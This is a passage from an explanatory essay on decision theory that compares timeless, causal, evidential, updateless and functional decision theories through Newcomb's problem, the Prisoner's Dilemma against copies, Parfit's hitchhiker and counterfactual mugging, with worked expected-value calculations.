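A causal theorist can accept every diagram so far and still ask why she should imagine her alternatives by varying the output of a computation rather than the movement of her hand. Yudkowsky offers several arguments, including the one in the last section about Bob and his thousand games. TDT lets Bob use one diagram both to forecast other players and to choose for himself. Altair's version doesn't fully share this advantage, because when something leads into the logical node, an agent that intervenes also chooses by a different diagram from the one it forecasts with.

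Yudkowsky also used Bob's case to make his most distinctive objection to CDT, which is that a CDT agent evaluates its options by imagining a world it can see is inconsistent. If Andy expects to take both boxes, then to evaluate one-boxing under CDT he has to imagine the same computation returning "both" at seven and "one" at eight.

The causal theorist can fairly reply that TDT agents also imagine impossible things. Andy's computation has only one output. If it is "one box", then supposing that it returned "both" is like supposing that 678 × 987 is 669,168 rather than 669,186. Andy doesn't yet know which of TDT's suppositions is impossible, but he can tell at once that one calculation can't have two answers. So TDT's advantage depends on Andy not knowing his own output, and it would disappear if he could work out his choice before making it.

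The charge of inconsistency also applies to fewer cases than TDT's advice does. When the Predictor is 99.9% accurate, a one-boxer finds an empty box once in a thousand games, so a CDT agent who imagines this outcome is imagining something rare but consistent. TDT still recommends one-boxing here, as it does at any accuracy above 50.05%, so inconsistency can't be the whole reason to one-box. For these Predictors, the objection to CDT has to be that it gives too much weight to an improbable world, an objection evidentialists had been making for decades.

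The theory's name comes from another argument. Two-boxers often say that nobody can change the past. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can change the future either, because there is only ever one future. A choice *determines* the future, in the sense that what happens depends on how the agent decides. If determining something doesn't mean changing it, then the agent's computation may determine the forecast too, even though the forecast is already in place.

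Yudkowsky's point rebuts a careless argument for taking both boxes, but not a careful one. Lewis and Joyce can avoid the word "change" by saying that the future depends causally on what the agent does now and that the contents of the box do not. The point allows for a second kind of dependence, on the output of a computation, but it doesn't establish that an agent should base choices on that dependence.

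Yudkowsky also considers a causal theorist who says that when she imagines pressing a button, she imagines an outside force pressing it. This would make her picture consistent, because the computation would have returned "both" on each occasion before something pushed Andy's hand towards one box. A one-boxer can object that no such force will act. If Andy takes one box, he will do so because he decided to, and the Predictor will have allowed for that. The causal theorist can answer that imagining an outside force isolates the effects of an act. Clinical researchers assign treatments by coin toss for the same purpose, and their results help doctors who never toss coins. But the analogy also supports the one-boxer. Doctors can learn from a trial what a drug does when their reasons for prescribing it make no further difference to the patient, but in Newcomb's problem the agent's reasons for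 choosing may be exactly what the Predictor examined.

A side bet can test whether this way of imagining things gives a causal theorist false beliefs. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays $100 if the forecast matches her choice. The forecast is 99.9% accurate, so the ticket is worth $99.90. If she is sure that she will take both boxes, she thinks the opaque one is almost certainly empty, and she values the ticket correctly. She goes wrong only if she gives the box an even chance of being full and doesn't revise this as she deliberates. Then she values the ticket at $50 whichever act she considers, and would sell it for $60. Schwarz's version of CDT avoids this mistake by requiring an agent to choose by the beliefs she has at the end of deliberation. The bet therefore counts only against a causal theorist who fails to revise her beliefs, since one who does revise them can predict the forecast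 accurately and still take both boxes.

Together these arguments make TDT's way of imagining alternatives look reasonable and answer some bad objections to it, but none gives a causal theorist a decisive reason to adopt it. The paper's appeal to reflective consistency is stronger but, as with Rachel, depends on which problems count as fair.

### Is TDT a version of EDT?

The 2010 version of TDT uses ordinary conditional probability and gives the same numbers as EDT in Newcomb's problem. One might therefore suspect that it is EDT, applied by an agent with a better model of itself.

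Give an evidential theorist Yudkowsky's diagram and let her know exactly which computation she is running, though not what it will return. If her body reliably carries out the result, she takes one box if and only if C returns "one box". So

p(x | a) = p(x | C = a)

and the formulas for EDT and TDT have the same value for every act. With an exact simulation, she values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. In the gum case, she already knows which computation she runs, so learning what it returns tells her nothing more about her genes, and she chews.

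This improves on Eells's version of the tickle defence, under which a self-aware evidentialist takes both boxes. An agent can know her beliefs, her desires and even her whole program without knowing what the program will return. That knowledge screens off the gene from her choice, because the gene affects only which program she has, but it doesn't screen off the forecast, which depends on what the program returns. EDT then recommends the same choices as TDT in both cases, without a new rule.

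*Is EDT correct* suggests that the evidentialist might not have to draw the logical nodes, because ordinary EDT probably doesn't differ from a "logical" EDT unless someone deliberately separates logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty. Its example is a system trained on past records to predict what follows from what. Conditioning such a system on an act changes its estimates of everything correlated with the act, including mathematical facts.

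Altair's version is harder to describe as EDT. He calls the addition of logical nodes "an addendum to CDT", and his version departs from an evidential one in both the case of the digit of π and the case of the woman who doesn't know her program. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* similarly suggests that CDT would always do at least as well as EDT if it had the right causal structure, and describes supplying that structure as part of TDT and its successor, FDT. On this view, a TDT agent reasons causally but recognizes that she is choosing for every place where her computation runs.

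One related proposal, by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, whose work Altair discusses, keeps causal diagrams and adds nodes for the agent's intentions. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's reply to the writer Gary Drescher, instead considers a rule without interventions, under which the agent selects whichever action implies, by its own system of inference, the facts it most prefers.

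The charge is therefore mostly right about the rule in the 2010 paper and mostly wrong about Altair's. It is also less damaging than it sounds, because an evidentialist who has only the medical statistics still gives up the gum, and one who treats the two calculators as independent still misprices the bets on them. Modeling a choice as the output of a computation corrects these mistakes, and that model was Yudkowsky's main contribution. The paper doesn't settle whether correlations between mathematical facts should count as reasons to act, and the cases where the two versions disagree depend on that question.

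### The algorithm that the paper postponed

Yudkowsky states his rule but postpones presenting a formal algorithm, because he first wants to justify the basic rule and to add some further steps, which he relates to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. The paper ends during the discussion of change and determination, without presenting the algorithm.

Altair's paper, which MIRI released in April 2013, partly fills the gap. MIRI's announcement described its formulation of TDT as more precise than Yudkowsky's, though the paper covers less ground. In Altair's formulation, all three theories pick the act with the highest expected utility and differ only in how they alter the diagram before calculating it. This makes TDT a definite procedure for anyone who already has a diagram with its logical nodes in place. The procedure doesn't include the further steps that Yudkowsky had in mind. Altair also doesn't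 apply TDT to his own medical example, about toxoplasmosis and cats, where he compares only EDT and CDT.

The procedure still assumes that the agent can make several judgements. The agent must place the logical nodes, which Altair admits is "not yet an algorithmic process", work out what causes what, and decide which of its uncertainties are about mathematics and which are about the world. In the two problems here, a human reader makes these judgements from the story, deciding that Andy's copy shares his node and that the gene does not. The arithmetic that gives the verdicts is short, but it depends on these judgements.

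## The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy or a similar player

Much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether the Predictor's rewards are fair. The Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same question about rational choice, but nobody in it makes predictions or hands out prizes. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without communicating and without seeing the other's choice. Your payoff comes first in each pair:

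| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners who can each betray the other for a lighter sentence. Any payoffs work as long as each player ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. The payoffs are utilities, so they already include any concern a player has for the other.

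The usual argument for defecting is the dominance argument again. Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Your choice has no causal influence on theirs, so you should defect. If the other player reasons the same way, you each get 1 when you could each have had 3.

Decision theorists usually discuss the *one-shot* game, played only once, because players who will meet again have a causal reason to protect their reputations. But that reason can disappear if everyone knows which round is the last. Yudkowsky shows this for Newcomb's problem played five times. A causal agent has no reason to take one box in round five, and the Predictor knows this. So nothing the agent does in round four can affect round five, which removes the reason to take one box in round four, and so on back to the first round. The same argument works if the agent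 knows only that the game will end before some enormous number of rounds.

### Is it the same problem as Newcomb's?

David Lewis thought so. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he changed the payoffs to make the resemblance obvious. Each prisoner may take $1,000 from a transparent box or leave it there. Each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the thousand. The possible winnings are then exactly those of Newcomb's problem:

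| | The other leaves the $1,000 | The other takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| You leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Lewis concluded that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. The two problems still seem to differ, because your million depends on a prediction of your choice in Newcomb's problem and on the other prisoner's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lewis replied that nobody has to make a prediction. Your million only has to depend on some process that *could* serve to predict your choice, whether it happens before, during or after the choice. Putting a replica of you in the same situation and seeing what it does would be a very good process of this kind, and the other prisoner is such a replica if he is enough like you.

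Even a poor replica is enough for EDT to recommend leaving the thousand. With these sums, the other prisoner only has to be more than 50.05% likely to choose as you do, the same threshold as for the Predictor. Lewis therefore thought that Newcomb problems were common in real life. As a causal theorist, he also thought both prisoners should take the thousand.

José Luis Bermúdez objected to Lewis's argument in a 2013 article, *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem: Why Lewis's Argument Fails*. The argument requires a prisoner to believe that the other's choice is a good guide to her own. But if she believes this, she takes only two of the four outcomes seriously. Either both of them leave the thousand and she gets $1,000,000, or both take it and she gets $1,000. A Prisoner's Dilemma needs four possible outcomes, ranked in a particular order, so from her point of view she isn't in one.

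This objection works best for an exact copy. If the other prisoner matches her 80% of the time, each of the four outcomes can easily happen, and the theories still differ. The objection also seems to prove too much, since it would turn Newcomb's problem with a perfect Predictor into a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000, yet two-boxers still recommend taking both boxes. Bermúdez may be right that a game theorist shouldn't call the copy's game a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the name doesn't change the arguments for and against taking the thousand.

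### An exact copy

Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the other player is an exact copy of you, made a moment ago and placed in an identical room. Each of you cares only about your own payoff. For CDT's calculation, let q be the probability that the copy cooperates.

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 3 | 1 |
| CDT | 3q | 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q |
| TDT | 3 | 1 |

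Under EDT, your cooperating is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates, so you compare 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and EDT recommends cooperating. CDT holds fixed the probability q that the copy cooperates while you vary your own act. Defecting then has an expected payoff 1 + q higher than cooperating, whatever the value of q. Two CDT agents who are copies of each other therefore both defect and get 1 each.

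TDT calculates the same payoffs as EDT, but for a different reason. You and the copy run the same computation on the same inputs, so TDT represents it as one logical node with arrows to both choices, just as one product determined what two calculators displayed. If the computation returns "cooperate", you both cooperate and you get 3, and if it returns "defect", you both defect and you get 1. TDT therefore recommends cooperating, even if you don't care about the copy or believe that you send it any signal.

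The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy is harder for a causal theorist to dismiss as unfair. In Newcomb's problem, she can object that someone has chosen to reward irrationality. Here the only other party is a player who has the same kind of goal and reasons exactly as she does. Anyone who cooperates with a copy of themselves gets 3 and anyone who defects gets 1, whatever decision theory they follow, so the game is decision-determined in Yudkowsky's sense.

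She can still make Rachel's reply, that the TDT agent did better because it faced a cooperator and she faced a defector. If they had swapped opponents, she would have got 5 and the TDT agent 0 (assuming it still cooperated). The TDT agent will answer that it never had a chance of getting 5, because if it had defected, its opponent would have defected too.

As in Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice depends on when the agent applies it. Before the copying, it would recommend installing a program that cooperates with its copy, but a minute afterwards it would recommend defecting.

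### A player who probably chooses alike

Most opponents are not copies. Suppose the other player matches your choice with probability p, whichever choice you make. Then

Cooperating: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 0 = 3p

Defecting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, or p > 5/7, so the other player has to match you a little more than 71% of the time.

| Chance of a match | Cooperating | Defecting |
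|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5/7 | about 2.14 | about 2.14 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Altair writes them as u₄, u₃, u₂ and u₁, from best to worst, which gives a general condition for cooperating:

p > (u₄ − u₁) / [(u₄ − u₁) + (u₃ − u₂)]

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 75%. It is above 50% in every Prisoner's Dilemma because the gap between the best and worst payoffs is always larger than the gap between the middle two. Altair suggests that it will often be reasonable to assume a better than even chance that the other player cooperates if you do, but that chance may still be below the threshold.

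The chance of a match may also differ between the two choices. If the other player cooperates with probability c when you cooperate and with probability d when you defect, cooperating is better when 3c > 1 + 4d. How the other player would respond to your defection therefore matters at least as much as how they would respond to your cooperation. For example, against someone who cooperates 90% of the time with cooperators and 60% of the time with defectors, you would get 2.7 on average by cooperating and 3.4 by defecting.

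#### What the probability has to measure

EDT and TDT can both use these formulas, but with different probabilities. Under EDT, p is the chance of a match given everything the agent knows, whatever the reason for the match. Under TDT, a match can count in favour of cooperating only to the extent that it depends on the output of the agent's own computation.

Suppose that records of earlier games show that two people from your town make the same choice 80% of the time, and all you know about your opponent is that they are from your town. Under EDT you should cooperate, since the expected payoff is 2.4 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting. But the records don't show why people's choices match. Perhaps only 20% of your neighbours decide by the same procedure as you. The other 80% reason in their own ways, and match you three times out of four because some families in the town tend to raise trusting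 people and others suspicious people. The overall rate would still be 80%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8.

A TDT agent would treat the upbringing like the gene in the gum case, because what its procedure returns today won't alter anyone's childhood. Suppose the agent thinks that half of the neighbours who reason differently will cooperate. The chance that its choice matches its neighbour's is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, where the first term is the chance of a match that depends on its own output and the second is chance agreement. The agent should therefore defect, for an expected payoff of 2.6 instead of the 1.8 it would get by cooperating.

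An evidentialist who knew her own temperament could also conclude, by the tickle defence, that she should defect, because she would learn nothing more from cooperating about how her neighbours grew up.

A shared past can still be a reason to cooperate under TDT if it gave both players the same way of deciding. In Altair's diagram of the game, the common causes might include studying decision theory at college or attending the same briefing beforehand. The players share a computation if the course taught them one procedure that both are now applying, but probably not if the briefing only put them both in a bad mood. Real shared pasts have both kinds of effect to some degree, and the standard description of the game omits them. Altair thinks this is largely why people can't agree on the right choice in the standard version, where they learn almost nothing about the opponent. EDT can't give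 an answer there either without the probabilities.

### Superrationality

The idea of cooperating because the other player reasons the same way is older than TDT. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called it *superrationality* in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He argued that if a problem looks the same to every player and has a single correct answer, then players who reason well enough will all find that answer. They can therefore ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently. Everybody then gets 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so they should cooperate.

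Orthodox game theory also assumes that both players are rational and know it. But each player can consider switching while the other's choice stays fixed, and a player who switches alone from mutual cooperation gains 2. Superrational players consider only cases where everyone uses the same strategy, and choose the best of those.

Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends and acquaintances, many of them scientists. He wrote to each of them, offering real money for a single choice, C or D, to be played against each of the other nineteen. He asked them not to discuss it with one another. The payoffs for each pair were $5, $3, $1 and $0, as in the table above. If everyone cooperated, each person would get 19 × $3 = $57. If everyone defected, each would get $19.

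Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each cooperator earned 5 × $3 = $15. Hofstadter was disappointed because he had expected people who thought hard about the problem to see that the others were thinking about it too.

The result is awkward for superrationality as practical advice. The chance that two of the twenty players, picked at random, chose alike is about 56%, well below 5/7. Each cooperator faced 5 cooperators among the other 19 players, and each defector faced 6, so cooperating wasn't even evidence that others would cooperate. Intelligent people given the same problem and the same information reached different answers. A player who received Hofstadter's letter had no way to know which of the others were superrational, even if Hofstadter could say afterward that the fourteen defectors were not.

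Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality. Hofstadter defined superrational thinkers as people who take into account that the others in their group are superrational too, so his argument applies when everyone in the group qualifies. TDT also handles uncertainty about the other players, because an agent can assign a probability to each opponent's sharing its computation and cooperate or defect accordingly. It doesn't assume that a problem has one correct answer that all good reasoners find, since two players with the same eccentric procedure are linked as closely as two perfect reasoners. The same rule covers Newcomb's problem, even though the Predictor doesn't face a similar choice.

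#### When copies should toss coins

Players who choose by the same procedure can still act differently if the procedure is random. Hofstadter imagined a trillionaire who writes to twenty people and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends a telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. If all twenty reason alike, and so all send a telegram or all refrain, nobody wins. Each should instead roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen number. The chance that exactly one person sends a telegram is then 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%.

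In this case the shared output is an instruction to randomise. Topper (2020) makes the same point in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, where two agents with identical decision algorithms will both decide to toss a coin, but the coins can land differently.

Randomising doesn't help copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. If each copy cooperates with probability x, independently of the other, each expects

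3x² + 5x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 3x − x²

This rises until x = 1, so both should cooperate for certain. But if defecting alone paid 10 instead of 5, each copy's expected payoff would be 1 + 8x − 6x², which is highest at x = 2/3. They would then average about 3.67 each, more than the 3 they get from mutual cooperation, because one of them gets 10 whenever their choices differ.

### Players who reason differently

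A TDT agent defects when the other player's choice doesn't depend on the agent's computation, because the dominance argument then applies again. If you know that the other player will defect whatever you decide, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If you know that the other player will cooperate whatever you decide, you get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Altair accepts that defecting is better in both cases.

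Some readers will find the second conclusion unpleasant, since the agent takes advantage of someone who would never have harmed it. But TDT is a theory about how to pursue whatever one values. An agent who minds exploiting a trusting person has different payoffs and may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Certain programs read each other's code and cooperate if they find a proof that the other will. Altair even criticizes these programs because they "waste" cooperation on opponents who always cooperate.

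The usual case is an opponent who might or might not share the agent's computation. Altair's diagram has a node for TDT's output, which leads to the agent's choice and possibly to the opponent's, and a separate node for whatever else the opponent might be running. Let t be the probability that the opponent shares the agent's computation, and n the probability that an opponent who doesn't share it will cooperate. Then

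Cooperating: 3t + 3n(1 − t)

Defecting: 1 + 4n(1 − t)

Cooperating is better when t > (1 + n)/(3 + n).

| Chance that an unrelated opponent cooperates (n) | Chance of a shared computation needed to cooperate (t) |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 33% |
| 50% | more than 43% |
| 100% | more than 50% |

The middle row is equivalent to the 5/7 threshold. If t is 3/7 and half of the unrelated opponents cooperate, the chance of a match is 3/7 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 5/7.

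A TDT agent needs a stronger reason to cooperate when unrelated opponents are more likely to cooperate, because defecting gains 2 against an unrelated cooperator but only 1 against an unrelated defector. The agent may therefore defect among strangers who usually cooperate, even if it would cooperate among strangers who usually defect.

TDT can recommend cooperating even when the opponent doesn't resemble the agent. Suppose the other player reasons quite differently but can predict your choice perfectly and always copies it. You get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, just as you would against a copy. TDT recommends cooperating because the other player's act depends on the output of your computation. Similarity is one common source of this dependence. It is much harder to say how similar two computations must be to count as the same, a problem that also affects TDT's successors.

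### Would such agents prosper in a population?

Topper puts the idea into an evolutionary setting, using a computer model in which agents that follow functional decision theory (FDT) compete directly with agents that follow other theories. FDT is the successor to TDT, and an FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would give the best result. Topper compares FDT with both EDT and CDT, argues that it does well in classical problems from game theory, and thinks the lessons extend to humans.

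The model treats a decision procedure as a deterministic function. It takes a full description of the problem, including everything the agent knows about the other players, and returns an act or an instruction to randomise. Two agents with the same procedure and the same description must therefore get the same output. This is a reasonable way to study what FDT implies for such agents, but it can't show how often real agents are linked in this way.

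The outcome also depends a lot on whether agents can recognise others that follow the same decision theory. A simple example (not Topper's) is a population in which a share f of the agents follow FDT, the rest follow CDT, and random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

If everyone can tell who follows which theory, FDT agents cooperate with one another and defect against CDT agents. They average 3f + (1 − f) = 1 + 2f, while CDT agents always get 1. FDT agents do better however few of them there are, as long as they sometimes meet.

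If agents can't tell which theory an opponent follows, each FDT agent has to make one choice for all opponents. If FDT agents are a fraction f of the population, they average 3f by cooperating and would get 1 by defecting, so they cooperate when f is more than a third. CDT agents defect against everyone, so when FDT agents cooperate, CDT agents average 5f + (1 − f) = 1 + 4f. When f is 60%, FDT agents average 1.8 and CDT agents 3.4. Selection would favour CDT until f fell to a third, after which FDT agents would defect too and everyone would get 1.

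The FDT agents in this second population are right to cooperate by their own standards. At 60%, each gets 1.8 by cooperating and would get only 1 if FDT agents defected. They lose ground because others gain even more from their cooperation. An evolutionary contest is therefore an imperfect test of a decision theory, because agents succeed in it by earning more than their rivals, while the theory is about earning as much as one can.

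### What people and language models choose

In *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky studied how people reason about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Eighty Princeton undergraduates played a long series of games on a computer, for money, against a new opponent each time. Several of the games were one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and each of these came up three times, spread among the other games. The students chose once without knowing the opponent's move, once knowing that the opponent had cooperated, and once knowing that the opponent had defected.

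| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the opponent's move | 37% |

If people chose by the dominance argument, the rate in the last row should be close to the others. Someone who would defect after learning that the other player cooperated, and also after learning that the other player defected, has no obvious reason to cooperate before learning which is true. Yet in about a quarter of cases, a student defected in both informed versions of a game and cooperated in the uninformed one.

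Shafir and Tversky thought that people often fail to think through each possibility while they are uncertain. They also suggested that people act *as if* their choice could influence the opponent's, without really believing it, and called this "quasi-magical thinking". An evidentialist would be less critical of some of the students, because one's own choice can be evidence about the opponent's move while that move is unknown. Once the move is known, the choice provides no further evidence about it, and EDT recommends defecting. The pattern in the table is what EDT would predict for someone who believed that the opponent was very likely to choose as she did. The experiment doesn't establish that the students believed this, and they had little reason to, since they were playing against strangers in a laboratory.

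Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) put such questions to language models in *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems*. They found that the models of the time differed widely in which theory's answers they favoured, and that models which reasoned more accurately about these problems tended to lean towards EDT.

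## Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

In the problems so far, the agent chose without knowing the fact that mattered most, such as what the opaque box held or what her copy would do. If she has already seen that fact, her act is no longer evidence about it, so the usual EDT argument for taking one box no longer applies. It is also less clear that her computation can determine something she has already seen. Yet agents who would give up money in such cases often do far better on average than agents who wouldn't.

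### Three cases

The first case is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). The Predictor is 99% accurate. It puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. In this case, the agent sees the $1,000,000 in the second box before she chooses.

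Both CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, since she can see that this yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But consider her *policy*, the rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. If the second box is empty, she may as well take the thousand, so the only open question is what to do if it is full. Before she walks in, the two policies are worth:

Taking one box if it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

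Taking both boxes if it is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The Predictor has to forecast what she would do *on seeing a full box*. If it forecast only whether she will take one box, an agent who takes just the second box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full would make every forecast wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such contradictions by letting accurate predictions depend on the agent's decision rule rather than her act.

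An evidentialist would pay for a blindfold, because without one she will take both boxes and the Predictor will foresee it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. This objection doesn't apply to a causal theorist, who takes both boxes with or without the blindfold.

When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers turned out to be evidentialists. Many of them agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both are transparent. They were arguing from the benefits of being committed to one-boxing, which don't depend on whether the agent can see the money.

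The second case, *Parfit's hitchhiker*, comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying costs $1,000 and brings her nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. An agent who knows this about herself can't honestly promise to pay. The two policies are worth:

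Paying: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990

Refusing: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

The policy of paying is better by $979,010, the same difference as between the policies for the transparent boxes. Subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff in the transparent-box problem gives the payoffs in the driver problem. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore distrust the common intuition that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that it may come from the way people picture the two stories, or from the thought that refusing would betray a rescuer.

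The equivalence means that someone who cares only about these payoffs should treat the cases alike, but it doesn't determine whether to keep the money. A causal theorist can keep it in both cases and attribute the urge to pay the driver to gratitude, which the payoffs leave out.

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed the third case, *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, so paying now would certainly lose her $100. But if the predictor is never wrong, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, compared with $0 for refusing.

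| | Cost of paying now | Advantage of the paying policy in advance | Chance that someone who would pay gets to choose | Chance that someone who would refuse gets to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, second box full | $1,000 | $979,010 | 99% | 1% |
| Hitchhiker, safe in the city | $1,000 | $979,010 | 99% | 1% |
| Counterfactual mugging, heads | $100 | $4,950 | 50% | 50% |

The last two columns show why counterfactual mugging is the hardest of the three. In the other cases, people who would refuse rarely get the chance, because hardly any of them see a full box or reach the city. In counterfactual mugging, people who would refuse are asked for money as often as anyone else, and those who refuse end up $100 richer than those who pay. A policy of paying makes money only when the coin lands tails, and the agent already knows it landed heads.

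### What timeless decision theory advises

A TDT agent learns from what she sees, but accounts of the theory differ on what she should do with an observation that depends on her own choice.

Yudkowsky addressed this in his 2009 reply to Drescher, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. If the agent already knows some of the consequences of her output, she should "recompute what they would have been if you'd had a different output". He calls this step important for the hitchhiker problem, which *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also lists among those TDT solves. The agent in the city knows that the driver rescued her, but the driver's decision depended on a forecast of what her computation would return there. When she supposes that it returns "refuse", she must also suppose that the driver left her in the desert, so she pays. By the same reasoning, an agent who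 sees a million dollars should take one box, because the full box is also a consequence of her output.

The short formula for TDT doesn't include this step. It weights outcomes by p(x | C = a), and if those probabilities are already conditioned on the box being full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. MacDermott and colleagues describe a theory that behaves this way, "updateful FDT". It lets the agent's choice determine the choices of her copies but also conditions on what she has observed, so it recommends taking both transparent boxes. They don't identify it with TDT and know of no earlier published version, but a TDT agent who conditioned on everything she saw would make the same choice. So TDT handles the first two cases if recomputing is part of the theory, as Yudkowsky clearly intended, but not otherwise.

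Recomputing doesn't help with counterfactual mugging, because the coin doesn't depend on the agent's computation. Whatever output she supposes, the coin has still landed heads, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing $0. TDT therefore recommends refusing. Yudkowsky thought in 2009 that a reflectively consistent agent would pay, but he said he had no general theory that recommended it. He left the matter open in *Ingredients*, where he wrote that "Nesov and Dai may have solved one such problem" with updateless decision theory.

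### Updateless decision theory

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that is best according to the probabilities she held before observing anything. In Wei Dai's original version, the agent's program S receives an input X that contains all its memories and perceptions. S also has a list of programs that might describe the world, and preferences about how they run. For each possible output, S estimates how those programs would run if S returned that output on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

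An ordinary reasoner would use X to rule out some of the programs and adjust the probabilities of the rest, but S doesn't. It can ignore a program that runs the same way whatever S returns for X, since that program adds the same amount to the value of every option. But it can't ignore a program merely because X shows that events went differently from how they go in that program.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program of this kind. The agent starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, its balance afterwards is:

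| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Keep it | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Although S has "heads" as its input, what happens on tails depends on its answer to that input, so the tails column stays in the calculation. Giving the $100 is better by $4,950. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability r about payers and refusers alike, a policy of paying raises the chance of the $10,000 on tails from 1 − r to r. Paying is better when

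0.5 × $10,000 × (2r − 1) > 0.5 × $100

which means that r must be above 50.5%.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, because its policy can assign different acts to different observations. Dai illustrates this with an urn containing five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw S states the probability of red and earns a score for accuracy. The policy with the best average score starts at 5/10, moves to 4/9 after a red ball or 5/9 after a white one, and so on. Ordinary updating would give the same probabilities, although S never updates.

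A comment under Dai's post describes the policy as a giant lookup table that the program's creator would write if they had enough time. The table would list the best output for every input S might receive, and S should return the output listed for the input it actually has.

Dai's first version did not quite do this, because it chose an output only for the input it had received. Suppose an experimenter copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and pays them both if one picks A and the other picks B. Copy 1 can't tell whether A is the better choice without knowing what its program returns for copy 2, and copy 2 has the same problem. Dai's 2010 revision has the agent choose a whole policy, such as "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2".

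The $4,950 also depends on an assumption about what else might have happened. There might have been a second predictor who, when its own coin lands tails, takes $10,000 from anyone who would have paid the first predictor on heads. An updateless agent still counts the second predictor after hearing the first one's request, because what the second does depends on her answer. If she thought the two predictors equally likely beforehand, their effects on tails would cancel, and paying would only cost her money. It may be reasonable to think the first predictor more likely, but the usual story doesn't establish this.

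### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, combines TDT's causal diagrams with the updateless approach. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as a generalisation of UDT.

FDT relies on *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. In the *Journal of Philosophy* version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) treat such systems as having identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons", even in counterfactual situations.

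Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to distinguish subjunctive dependence from mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are adding the same two numbers, their results subjunctively depend on the same sum. If both happen to be pink, their colours are only correlated, since buying a green calculator in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. They count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down what the Paris calculator displays, the copy depends on the display both causally and subjunctively.

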